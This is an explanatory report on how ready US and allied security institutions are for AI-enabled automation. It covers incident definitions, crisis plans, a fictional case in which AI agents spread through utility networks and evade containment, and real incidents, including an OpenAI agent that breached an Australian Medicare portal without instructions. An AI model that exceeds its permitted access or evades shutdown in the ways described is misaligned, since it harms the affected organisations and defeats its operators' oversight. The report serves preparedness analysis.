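# Are national security institutions prepared for threats from AI-enabled automation?

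## What threats does AI-enabled automation create, and what would it mean to be prepared?

AI-enabled automation means using AI systems to do tasks, or chains of tasks, that people used to do, with little or no supervision at each step. Much of it relies on AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites. An engineer can give an agent a fault report in the evening and find a repair ready the next morning. The same abilities help people break into networks, produce propaganda and run weapons. They therefore matter to the institutions that deal with a country's emergencies: armed forces and defence ministries, intelligence agencies, cyber-security agencies, and the officials under the head of government who coordinate the others.

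In *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation and advises governments on AI, argues that deterrence and crisis response rest on a few old premises: serious threats arrive one at a time, leaders have time to deliberate, and investigators can establish who or what caused an attack (known as attribution). Radar can track a missile, for example, and even a cyber-attack eventually leaves a forensic trail. Dhar thinks AI upsets all of these premises at once. His article is a short opinion piece that isn't based on a count of incidents, so it can't settle how large the problem is, but the premises are still a useful checklist because different threats break different ones.

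### Four kinds of threat

People can use AI to attack faster or more cheaply. Suppose a criminal group reads about a new flaw in a program that hospitals use for patient records, and uses a few hundred AI agents to find every hospital that has not yet fixed it. The agents could finish in a night what would have taken a skilled team weeks. Defenders would have less time to respond and more people could afford to attack, even though the motive, the law and the target are all familiar. Dhar notes that openly available models can now do what took a government's resources a decade ago. This also makes attribution harder, because a sophisticated intrusion is no longer such strong evidence that one of a handful of states was responsible.

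An AI agent can also take harmful actions that nobody told it to take. For example, a company might ask an agent to complete a test, and the agent might break into another firm's server to get a file it needs. Nobody intended an attack, but to the victim the intrusion would look exactly like one by whoever owns the machines the agent runs on. If those machines are in a rival country, the misunderstanding could be more dangerous than the intrusion.

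Another danger is that automated military or infrastructure systems react to each other too fast for people to intervene. For example, two rival navies in a narrow strait might each have automated defences against drones. One system mistakes a drifting drone for a threat and jams its signals. The other side's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and launches interceptors, and the first system launches its own. This could happen before an officer on either ship has finished reading the first alert, and every machine would have done what its owners set it to do. A similar chain reaction can occur in power grids, when automatic controls disconnect a plant to protect it, the load shifts to neighbouring plants, and their controls disconnect them as well.

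AI-enabled automation can also overwhelm institutions through volume. Dhar writes that before the 2024 US election, governments showed they could identify and answer individual deepfakes (fabricated but realistic recordings or images of real people) within hours, but that nobody can convene that kind of response ten thousand times. The fakes don't need to be especially clever to exceed that capacity. Similarly, investigations that take weeks are tolerable when incidents are rare, but not when they happen daily.

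Real emergencies will combine these threats. A hostile group that runs many agents creates problems of both speed and volume, and a flood of false alarms could trigger a conflict between two automated defences.

### How fast agents are improving

The most useful public figures on what agents can do come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber-security, and then run AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,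 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon will grow roughly tenfold in a year.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "27-hour" task may take an agent a few hours. The tasks are also tidy, with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work.

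The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. This matters less to a planner than the size of the factor suggests, because at the current pace horizons grow that much in a little over four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change too.

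A system that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for a commander, but it is often good enough for an attacker, who loses little from a failed attempt and can start the next one at once. METR's testing illustrates how quickly attempts can be repeated. A full evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 separate runs, which in principle take about a day.

Progress may be speeding up. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even without acceleration, if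 a ministry revised its crisis plan every two years, agents' time horizon would grow about a hundredfold between the first revision and the second.

### Doctrine, plans, playbooks, counter-measures and exercises

People often use "having a plan" to cover several different things, and an institution may have some of them and lack others.

- Doctrine is an institution's agreed principles for how it acts in a type of situation. Its people train in them, so that they can act sensibly in a case nobody foresaw.
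- A response plan is a document that assigns roles and authority for a type of emergency before it happens.
- A playbook is a step-by-step guide to what particular people do in a particular kind of incident.
- A counter-measure is a means of stopping or limiting the threat, such as a tool that cuts an agent off from the network.
- An exercise is a rehearsal. In a table-top exercise officials play their roles in a fictional crisis by talking it through; in a drill, staff carry out the steps with the real equipment.

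Each of these depends on the others. A playbook step such as "disconnect the affected systems" needs a plan that gives somebody the authority to disconnect them and a counter-measure that can do it. The plan needs a doctrine, because whoever drafts it has to know whether keeping a service running matters more than stopping the intruder. Only an exercise or a real emergency will show whether the director with the authority can be reached at four in the morning. What people learn from either should be used to update the doctrine as well as the phone list.

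The gap between a plan and a doctrine is the least obvious of these, so an invented example may help. A national election authority has a response plan for deepfakes. Within four hours, a duty officer takes the report, a forensic team examines the recording, a named director contacts the candidate and the online platforms, and a spokesperson issues a correction. The staff have successfully rehearsed this with a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race.

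Two days before the vote, ten thousand clips appear, many of them about local candidates and the opening hours of polling stations. The plan still applies to every clip, but with three teams working around the clock at four hours a clip, the authority can deal with only eighteen a day and will need about a year and a half to finish. Doubling the teams would only halve that time. The staff must decide whether to treat the clips as ten thousand incidents or as one campaign that calls for one decision. They must also decide which fakes to leave unanswered, given that voters may take silence for confirmation, and whether software may label clips as false without an official looking at each one, when some of those clips will be genuine. A general warning to distrust all recordings would be quick, but it would also discredit the real ones. An authority that had settled these questions of doctrine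 in advance might cope with the ten thousand clips using the same staff and much the same plan.

Dhar sketches what a newer security doctrine might contain. Governments would treat digital infrastructure as strategic terrain, allies would share protocols for threat intelligence and incident response, and states would be able to act together below the threshold of armed conflict. They would also invest in resilience against threats that they cannot deter and that come too often to handle one by one. Only the last of these would help the election authority, because it would aim to hold a sound election despite the fakes instead of trying to answer every one. The others are goals for governments, and somebody would still have to turn them into principles that a duty officer could apply.

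Being prepared for a given threat means that the people on duty know what they are trying to protect, who may decide, which steps to take and which tools to use, and that they have practised the response. How quickly they must act depends on the threat. For a fleet of automated defences, a decision that takes an hour comes too late, so people have to make the important choices beforehand and build them into the machines.

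### The stages of an incident

Cyber-security teams handle incidents in stages, and US agencies have applied the same approach to AI. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), groups ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks.

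The title continues "in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. The technology industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, which the guidance does not cover. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on departments' websites. Existing statutes still use "artificial intelligence".

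The agent that broke into another firm's server illustrates the stages. To prepare, its operator limits what the agent can reach, decides who may stop it and runs drills. To detect a problem, staff need working monitors so they can notice the agent connecting to a machine it should not be using. To respond, they save the records of what the agent did and shut the activity down. To recover, they confirm that they have closed the route out before they let any agent resume work. Then they report to the firm whose server the agent entered, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

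In an ordinary cyber-attack, hours or days may pass between detection and response without disaster, and automation shortens that interval the most. The agencies also point out that agents are nondeterministic, so the same agent may behave differently when given the same task again. Investigators therefore can't rely on rerunning the task to learn what happened, which makes the records from the first run more valuable.

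### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The agencies' central term is "control incident", an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set a task's limits or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never specifically prohibited it in writing. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

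An agent's action is "uninstructed" here only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed if the agent was following commands that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or if the action resulted from a hidden flaw that somebody deliberately planted in the model. Two events that look identical on a monitor can therefore fall into different categories, and responders may not learn which one they have until well into the investigation. The first step in both cases is to stop the agent.

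A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, an information system or the information in it. US law describes a cybersecurity incident as an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that violates rules such as security and acceptable-use policies. An agent that compromises someone else's computer system without being directed to, as in the server example, causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident, and a criminal who orders an agent to steal data from a bank causes only a cybersecurity incident. The overlap is probably wider than these examples suggest, because an agent that exceeds its permissions inside its own operator's network violates such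 policies and so would seem to meet both definitions.

Two of the four threats may fit neither category. Rival automated defences can escalate against each other without a break-in, even while every system stays within its operator's limits. Someone can also post ten thousand deepfakes on public platforms without compromising any computer. The agencies reasonably wrote their definitions for developers and testers of AI agents, but this leaves responsibility for such events to whatever plans already exist for elections, power cuts, public disorder or military alerts.

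## How well do existing crisis plans fit an emergency driven by AI?

If AI agents disrupted American utilities tomorrow, officials would turn to plans written for other kinds of emergency. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, names the federal agencies that lead the response to a serious cyber incident. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, from the same year, sets out how those agencies work with each other, companies, and state and local governments. The National Response Framework covers physical consequences, such as a city without water, whatever the cause.

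### Who leads, and how agencies coordinate

The White House directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An incident, or a group of related incidents, is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Neither definition requires an attacker, and the directive's opening lines list malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity.

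Officials divide the response into four "lines of effort", which run at the same time:

- Threat response means investigating, gathering evidence, establishing attribution and disrupting whoever is responsible. The Department of Justice leads, mainly through the FBI.
- Asset response means helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads, and CISA now does this work.
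- Intelligence support means building a picture of the threat and finding gaps in it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.
- The affected organisation keeps itself running and deals with its customers, its legal duties and the press. When the victim is a private company, the federal government typically plays no part in this.

Two bodies coordinate the work. The Cyber Response Group is a standing committee under the National Security Council (NSC), where senior officials from the main departments, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies settle policy. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group forms for a particular incident and coordinates operations. It forms when the NSC's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group order it, or when any two participating agencies request it. One must form if a significant incident affects infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland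 Security has listed because a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country.

A coordination group cannot command agencies, which keep control of their own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) adds that every agency that regularly sits on the Cyber Response Group must have procedures for a surge beyond its normal capacity and a trained senior executive ready to join a coordination group. Agencies must also practise, and a report on a coordination group's performance is due within 30 days after it disbands.

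The response plan builds on this structure, but it is out of date. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024. That December it released only a draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and it took comments until 14 February 2025, according to its web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Matthews, in the Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (about November 2026), still describes the update as a draft. CISA does not appear to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan presumably still applies. Even the draft predates most of the growth in AI agents' abilities that METR has measured.

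CISA calls the plan a flexible framework and "not a step-by-step instruction manual", and nobody outside the federal government has to follow it. The most useful part of the draft lists the key decisions, who makes each one and what information they need. Officials respond according to a six-level severity scale. In the table below, the descriptions follow Matthews and the last column follows the draft.

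| Level | Colour | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | The plan does not apply |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | The plan does not apply |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | Agencies may use parts of the plan |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable impact on, for example, public safety or the economy | The incident is "significant", and a coordination group may form |
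| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences likely | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives | As for level 3 |

The plan covers only the cyber side of an incident. Other agencies look after people and physical infrastructure under separate arrangements, including the National Response Framework, and usually coordinate through their own group. If an incident has both cyber and physical effects, the annex requires that group to combine with the cyber group.

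### A fictional case

Suppose the pumps at a city's water utility stop at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, though no operator has shut them off. By breakfast a second city has lost water pressure, and breakers have opened at two electricity distributors in other states. By evening the problem has reached eleven utilities in four cities. Technicians find AI agents in the control networks, some running on rented cloud servers and others on hijacked office computers. When a technician closes one route, the agents look for another. They use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer can't withdraw it. Nobody claims responsibility. A hostile state or a criminal gang may have sent the agents, or a company may have given them a harmless task and lost track of them. The last case would be a control incident.

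The first utility can call CISA, the FBI or nobody. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a federal rule that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents is still awaiting White House review. If the utility does call, the directive works well, because the first federal agency to hear of an incident must quickly tell the others. But if the second utility calls only its security contractor, and the electricity distributors assume they have a software fault, hours pass before anyone sees the reports together.

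Next, the agencies on the Cyber Response Group have to agree on a severity level, or refer the question to the NSC if they can't. One stopped pumping station might rate yellow, while eleven failing utilities would rate red or black, but only if somebody decides they are part of the same incident. Analysts often link intrusions by shared tools and habits. AI agents that write fresh code for each target may leave fewer of those traces, so on Tuesday morning the timing of the failures could be almost the only evidence that they are connected.

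The plans work best at convening the coordination group. Any two agencies can request it, even if nobody knows who sent the AI agents or whether anyone did. By Tuesday night the FBI is collecting evidence from the servers, CISA is advising the utilities, and intelligence officers are looking for signs of a foreign government. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which are responsible for the water and energy sectors, supply people who know how pumps and substations work.

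On Wednesday the response starts to stall. CISA, the FBI and several companies have spent the night agreeing on instructions for closing the agents' route into the control networks. The instructions are correct, but the agents have found another way in. Cloud companies shut down some of the rented servers, and the remaining agents keep working from the office computers. The draft's list of key decisions doesn't cover what to do if the intruder keeps changing its methods faster than responders can agree on advice.

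The relief effort goes better because emergency managers know how to get tankers to a city without water and generators to a hospital without power, whether an AI agent, a gang or an ice storm caused the outage. The combined group also lets them ask the cyber team which district will get its supply back first.

After a week, all four cities have water and power. The utilities have wiped the infected machines and restored their backups. The lead agencies agree to wind down the response, but on the ninth day the pumps stop in a fifth city.

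### Few incidents, and time to convene

These plans rest on six assumptions: incidents are few, there is time to convene, an identifiable actor is behind the incidents, the affected system has an owner who can switch it off, the expertise is in government, and recovery means restoring a known good state. Not all of them fail in the fictional case, and the drafters had already dropped part of one.

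Serious cyber incidents have been rare so far. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* gives this rarity as a reason to plan, because responders in government and industry have had few chances to learn from experience. But a structure that forms a new group for each emergency depends on emergencies being rare, and a simple calculation shows that it can fail suddenly.

A hypothetical national team can handle three incidents at once and needs ten days for each, so it can close 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 incidents a day. If a new incident arrives every five days (0.2 a day), the team keeps up and has a third of its capacity to spare for weeks when several arrive together. If AI helps attackers triple the rate to 0.6 a day, the number of open incidents grows by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 a day. After 90 days, 54 incidents have arrived and the team has closed 27, leaving 27 open. A utility that calls for help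 on day 90 will wait nearly three months.

These figures are illustrative, but they help compare remedies. Doubling the team raises its capacity to 0.6 incidents a day, so the backlog stops growing but does not shrink. Halving the time spent on each incident or turning away every second caller has the same effect on the backlog. Treating related incidents as one could do much better. If incidents come in campaigns of six and the team can settle a whole campaign in ten days, only 0.1 campaigns arrive each day and the team can work off its backlog. The directive already allows officials to group related incidents, but they have to recognise the connection first, as the fictional case shows.

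Ten days is also optimistic for the largest incidents. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025), a US Army War College article, reconstructs the response to the SolarWinds attack. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers used the program, including several federal departments. The coordination group ran for 124 days, from 16 December 2020 to 19 April 2021. A team that could handle three incidents of that length at once would finish one about every 41 days.

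People who run infrastructure also worry about simultaneous emergencies. In February 2026 JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and other large firms launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to plan across industries. Its executive director, Michele Guido, said of a natural disaster that coincides with a major cyber-attack on the same region, "That's not how we plan" (Cybersecurity Dive, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, 2026). The alliance's members learnt from their annual exercises that preparations for a hurricane, which strikes one area, helped little when several emergencies happened at once.

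SolarWinds also shows how quickly officials can convene. CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December, and three days later the NSC declared the incident significant and formed the group. Those three days made little difference to a spying operation that had gone unnoticed for about nine months, but they would matter a great deal in the fictional case. At the speeds METR describes, one agent could use that time to attempt more than a dozen tasks that would each take a skilled person three working days, and whoever launched it could run hundreds of agents at once. Officials would convene faster if taps were running dry than they did over stolen documents, but even a group that met within three hours might be too late to catch the agents before they moved on.

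Delay in convening a coordination group does less harm where people can act without waiting for it. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, in May 2021, the company found the ransom note and shut the pipeline down the same day. President Biden declared an emergency two days later. Ihme and colleagues write that two of their three cases did not reach the threshold for a coordination group despite their national impact, and that this hampered coordination significantly. So a group may not form even when the country could use one, and someone has to be able to take the urgent steps whether or not it does.

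### An actor to find, and an owner to switch the system off

The formal definitions can apply without a culprit, but much of the response requires one. The White House made the Department of Justice responsible for threat response because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". Sanctions, arrests and counter-attacks all need a target, and finding one takes time. In the SolarWinds case, the coordination group took 20 days from its formation to point to Russia, and the White House imposed sanctions about four months after the group formed. Those delays are bearable if the attacker has stopped or only secrets were compromised, but much worse if utilities are still failing and a president is considering retaliation.

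Officials sometimes have to establish that there was no attacker. In November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's services, banks and air travel across the United States within a short period. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) said the administration saw no sign of a coordinated attack, state activity or any malign actor behind the outages. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that the week had been a mixture of attacks and outages, and that companies cause some outages by rushing out software updates without enough testing. She expects such weeks to become normal. If she is right, investigators will regularly have to separate attacks from accidents while both are happening.

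Another possibility is that a company owns the fictional agents without knowing what they are doing. The quickest way to stop them would then be to find the company and ask it to shut them down, but an investigation that concentrated on hostile states might take days to discover that a company owned them. The investigation could also face a legal limit that affected the SolarWinds response. The Russian operators worked through computers inside the United States, where the NSA may not carry out surveillance, and Ihme and colleagues write that this hindered the agency's intelligence collection. AI agents on rented American servers could present the same obstacle.

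The plans also rely heavily on system owners. Under the White House annex, the agency that owns a system decides when to restart it, even if the outage affects the public, and other agencies can only give written advice. This makes sense for pumps and substations, because their operators know what will break. Each utility in the fictional case can isolate its own control network and work the valves by hand, if it still has people who know how.

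The agents are harder to switch off. Each cloud company can close the servers it owns, but the office computers belong to hundreds of firms, some of them abroad, and most of these firms don't know that anything is wrong. CISA's draft notes that technology companies may be able to disrupt an attacker, and this has worked before. The day after Colonial Pipeline found its ransom note, the company, several other American firms and the government shut down key servers that the criminals were using. The shutdown worked because the criminals depended on a few machines. It would do less against agents that can copy themselves to new ones. Whether officials could order reluctant owners to act depends on emergency statutes, which the directive leaves unchanged.

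Owners may also have reasons to delay shutting down. Closing Colonial's pipeline limited the danger to its control systems, but it also led to panic buying and higher fuel prices along the East Coast. Dhar argues that critical infrastructure is increasingly privately owned and follows commercial logic, and that governments can't outsource their responsibility for public safety. In the fictional case, a power company would have to choose between causing a blackout itself and risking one caused by the agents. Its directors would reasonably want to know beforehand who will pay if the threat turns out to be minor.

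### Government expertise, and a known good state to restore

CISA writes that nobody has a comprehensive view of a major incident, and it expects to call on software vendors, cloud providers and private incident-response firms. The weakness is that non-federal members can join a coordination group only in limited circumstances. If the fictional agents used a model from a well-known developer, that developer's engineers would probably know more about its behaviour than anyone in the group, but they might not be included.

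The channels between government and industry have also weakened. During 2025 the Trump administration made deep staff cuts at CISA and abolished the council through which companies and officials could meet privately without worrying about antitrust law, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a think tank brief, reports that a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began on 1 July 2026 after more than a year with no formal framework. In late October, Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) described the agency as still recovering from the cuts. A week later, his *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that the administration's new AI task force did not include CISA. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA, which has the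 leading role in helping the fictional utilities, could therefore meet the government's AI specialists for the first time during the emergency.

Recovery is also difficult because it depends on having a version of the system that everyone trusts. After an ordinary intrusion, technicians wipe the affected machines, restore a clean backup, change the passwords and close the route the intruder used. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious code came inside an official update, so even a careful customer who wiped a server and reinstalled the latest version would have let the intruder back in.

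AI agents could cause the same trouble on a larger scale. During their week in the utilities' networks, they could alter backups, create accounts that look like those of ordinary employees, or leave small weaknesses that resemble honest mistakes. Many utilities will also be using their own AI agents for maintenance. If an intruder has tampered with one, comparing its behaviour before and after may prove little, because agents are nondeterministic. Under the draft plan, the lead agencies decide when to end the response based on its effectiveness and the full extent of the incident. In the fictional case, they know that the pumps are running, but they can't be sure that all the agents are gone.

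A known good state may not stay good for long, either. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations can either install security fixes at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems, or wait and leave the systems open to attackers who use AI. Last month's backup is in one sense the safest version, but it is also the most vulnerable because attackers have had a month to study its flaws. For a water utility, the most dependable state to return to might be manual operation, which is slower but out of the agents' reach.

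### Are small changes enough?

Defenders of the existing plans can point out that much of the fictional response went well. Most American emergency planning follows an "all-hazards" approach, in which one structure serves many kinds of emergency because people need much the same help in all of them. After the November outages, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged organisations to withstand every sort of technical failure, whether or not an attacker was involved. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports his suggestion that attention to the many software flaws found with AI might have overshadowed this need. A utility that can run its pumps by hand, for example, is better prepared for a disruption whether the cause is an AI agent, a failed update or a flood.

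Separate plans for each new technology can also slow the response, because somebody has to decide which plan applies. In the first hours of the fictional case, nobody knows that AI agents are responsible. With an "AI emergency plan" alongside the cyber plan, officials could have spent Tuesday morning arguing about which to use. A single structure avoids that argument. RAND lists rapid events, great uncertainty and an unknown cause among the ordinary challenges of a significant cyber incident, and recommends contingency plans to coordinate a fast response. On this view, AI makes familiar difficulties worse, and planners should add to existing plans.

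In its draft, CISA promises further plans for particular industries and contingencies, and an annex on AI agents could be one of them. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has since given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's ability to respond. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure is working with CISA to extend its playbooks across industries.

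*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers a fuller list of additions. It notes that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI-related risk, and proposes formal plans for specific AI scenarios, agreed triggers, regular drills, a clearer division of responsibilities, and a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. These ideas come from counter-terrorism, cyber-security and pandemic planning, which suggests that older methods can be adapted to AI. The proposals would have helped the first water utility, which did not know whom to call, and the agencies that took hours to connect the reports. They would have helped less on Wednesday, when everyone had been brought together but the AI agents were still acting faster than people could give advice.

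In *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, the defence analyst Robbin Laird (2026) argues that the problem goes deeper than missing plans, because crisis management itself assumes a kind of stability that AI is removing. He lists five conditions it relies on: the normal state of affairs is known, surprises stay within a limited range, intelligence agencies can see threats building, events take days or weeks, and human decisions drive them. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, though dangerous, met all five. President Kennedy knew who the opponent was and roughly what its missiles could do, and he had time to consult.

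Laird draws on an OpenAI paper on AI and international security to explain why the conditions are failing. AI could compress decades of research into a few years, so a defence ministry can't tell whether a weapon will stay useful for five years or fifty. Breakthroughs could happen inside a data centre, with no missile test for a satellite to photograph. Abilities could also jump instead of improving steadily, so rivals could appear evenly matched until one suddenly pulls ahead. Laird wants governments to practise "chaos management", which means building resilience to unknown threats instead of efficiency against known ones, adapting constantly instead of following planning cycles, and giving authority to people close to events.

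His argument is mostly about rivalry between great powers, and he bases it on OpenAI's projections and his own fieldwork with the US Marines and other forces. It doesn't fully apply to a water utility. In the fictional case, two of his conditions largely hold for the physical effects. Everyone knows what normal water pressure is, and there is a limit to what agents can do to a city through its pumps and breakers. The relief effort worked for these reasons. Within the networks, though, the case closely fits his description. The agents gave no warning that anyone noticed, each phase lasted hours, and perhaps no human decided on any of it.

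Each view therefore suits a different part of the emergency. All-hazards planning works for water, power and medical care, and Laird's essay gives no reason to rebuild the system that delivers them. Laird is right about containment, where the sequence of reporting, rating, convening and advising was too slow at every step. Small changes could shorten that sequence but not remove it. They also would not solve the backlog, because better triggers and hotlines would bring incidents to the national team sooner without helping it resolve any of them.

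Distributed authority would help the fictional utilities more than Laird's other remedies. If the night operator could have disconnected the control network at two in the morning without asking anyone, the agents might have lost access within hours. But she would also be responsible for a decision with serious consequences. An operator who disconnects during a false alarm may cut off the water, and a few hundred operators acting on the same faulty warning could cause the emergency they were trying to prevent. She would need a clear rule for when to act, practice running the pumps by hand, and an assurance that she won't lose her job over a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong.

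## What have real incidents shown about readiness?

No government has yet reported an emergency as serious as the fictional one. In smaller incidents, spies have used AI agents to break into organisations, companies' AI agents have entered or misused government websites, and researchers using AI have found dangerous flaws in software that runs much of the web. Dates, emails and official complaints from these cases make it possible to check who noticed, whom they told and whether any plan covered what had happened.

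### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious use of Claude, the company's AI model. They concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using it to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

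Over the next ten days or so, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

Existing arrangements suited this case fairly well. People had ordered the intrusions, so it was a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident. Investigators had a culprit to pursue, and a company could cut off the culprit's access. Unusually, Anthropic could observe the whole campaign because every instruction passed through its service, while each victim could observe only its own network.

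### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

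OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learnt of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, and said that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

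The response was respectable for a routine software flaw. Staff confirmed the problem by the second working day after they opened the email. But the email also reported that an American company's AI agent had exploited the flaw in the government server without being instructed to. Services Australia had a procedure for handling the flaw, but not for handling the agent's actions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged incident processes "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity" but unsuited to novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

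This is another example of the gap between a plan and a doctrine. If staff had followed a simple principle, such as telling the national coordinator whenever an AI agent appears to have acted without instructions, someone could have done so on Friday afternoon.

OpenAI and the government largely agree about the damage. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed non-public files. That is consistent with OpenAI's email, which described the agent reading parts of internal program files and settings. Three other government systems might also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth,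 2026).

The dispute was mainly about the time taken to disclose the breach, which Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). PM&C judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate, but described OpenAI's cooperation since then as constructive. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

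Services Australia has its own history of late reporting. Auditors examined 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It had reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. These delays make it doubtful that a faster email would have led to an equally fast response, though they don't excuse OpenAI, because those reports were of a different type, about personal data.

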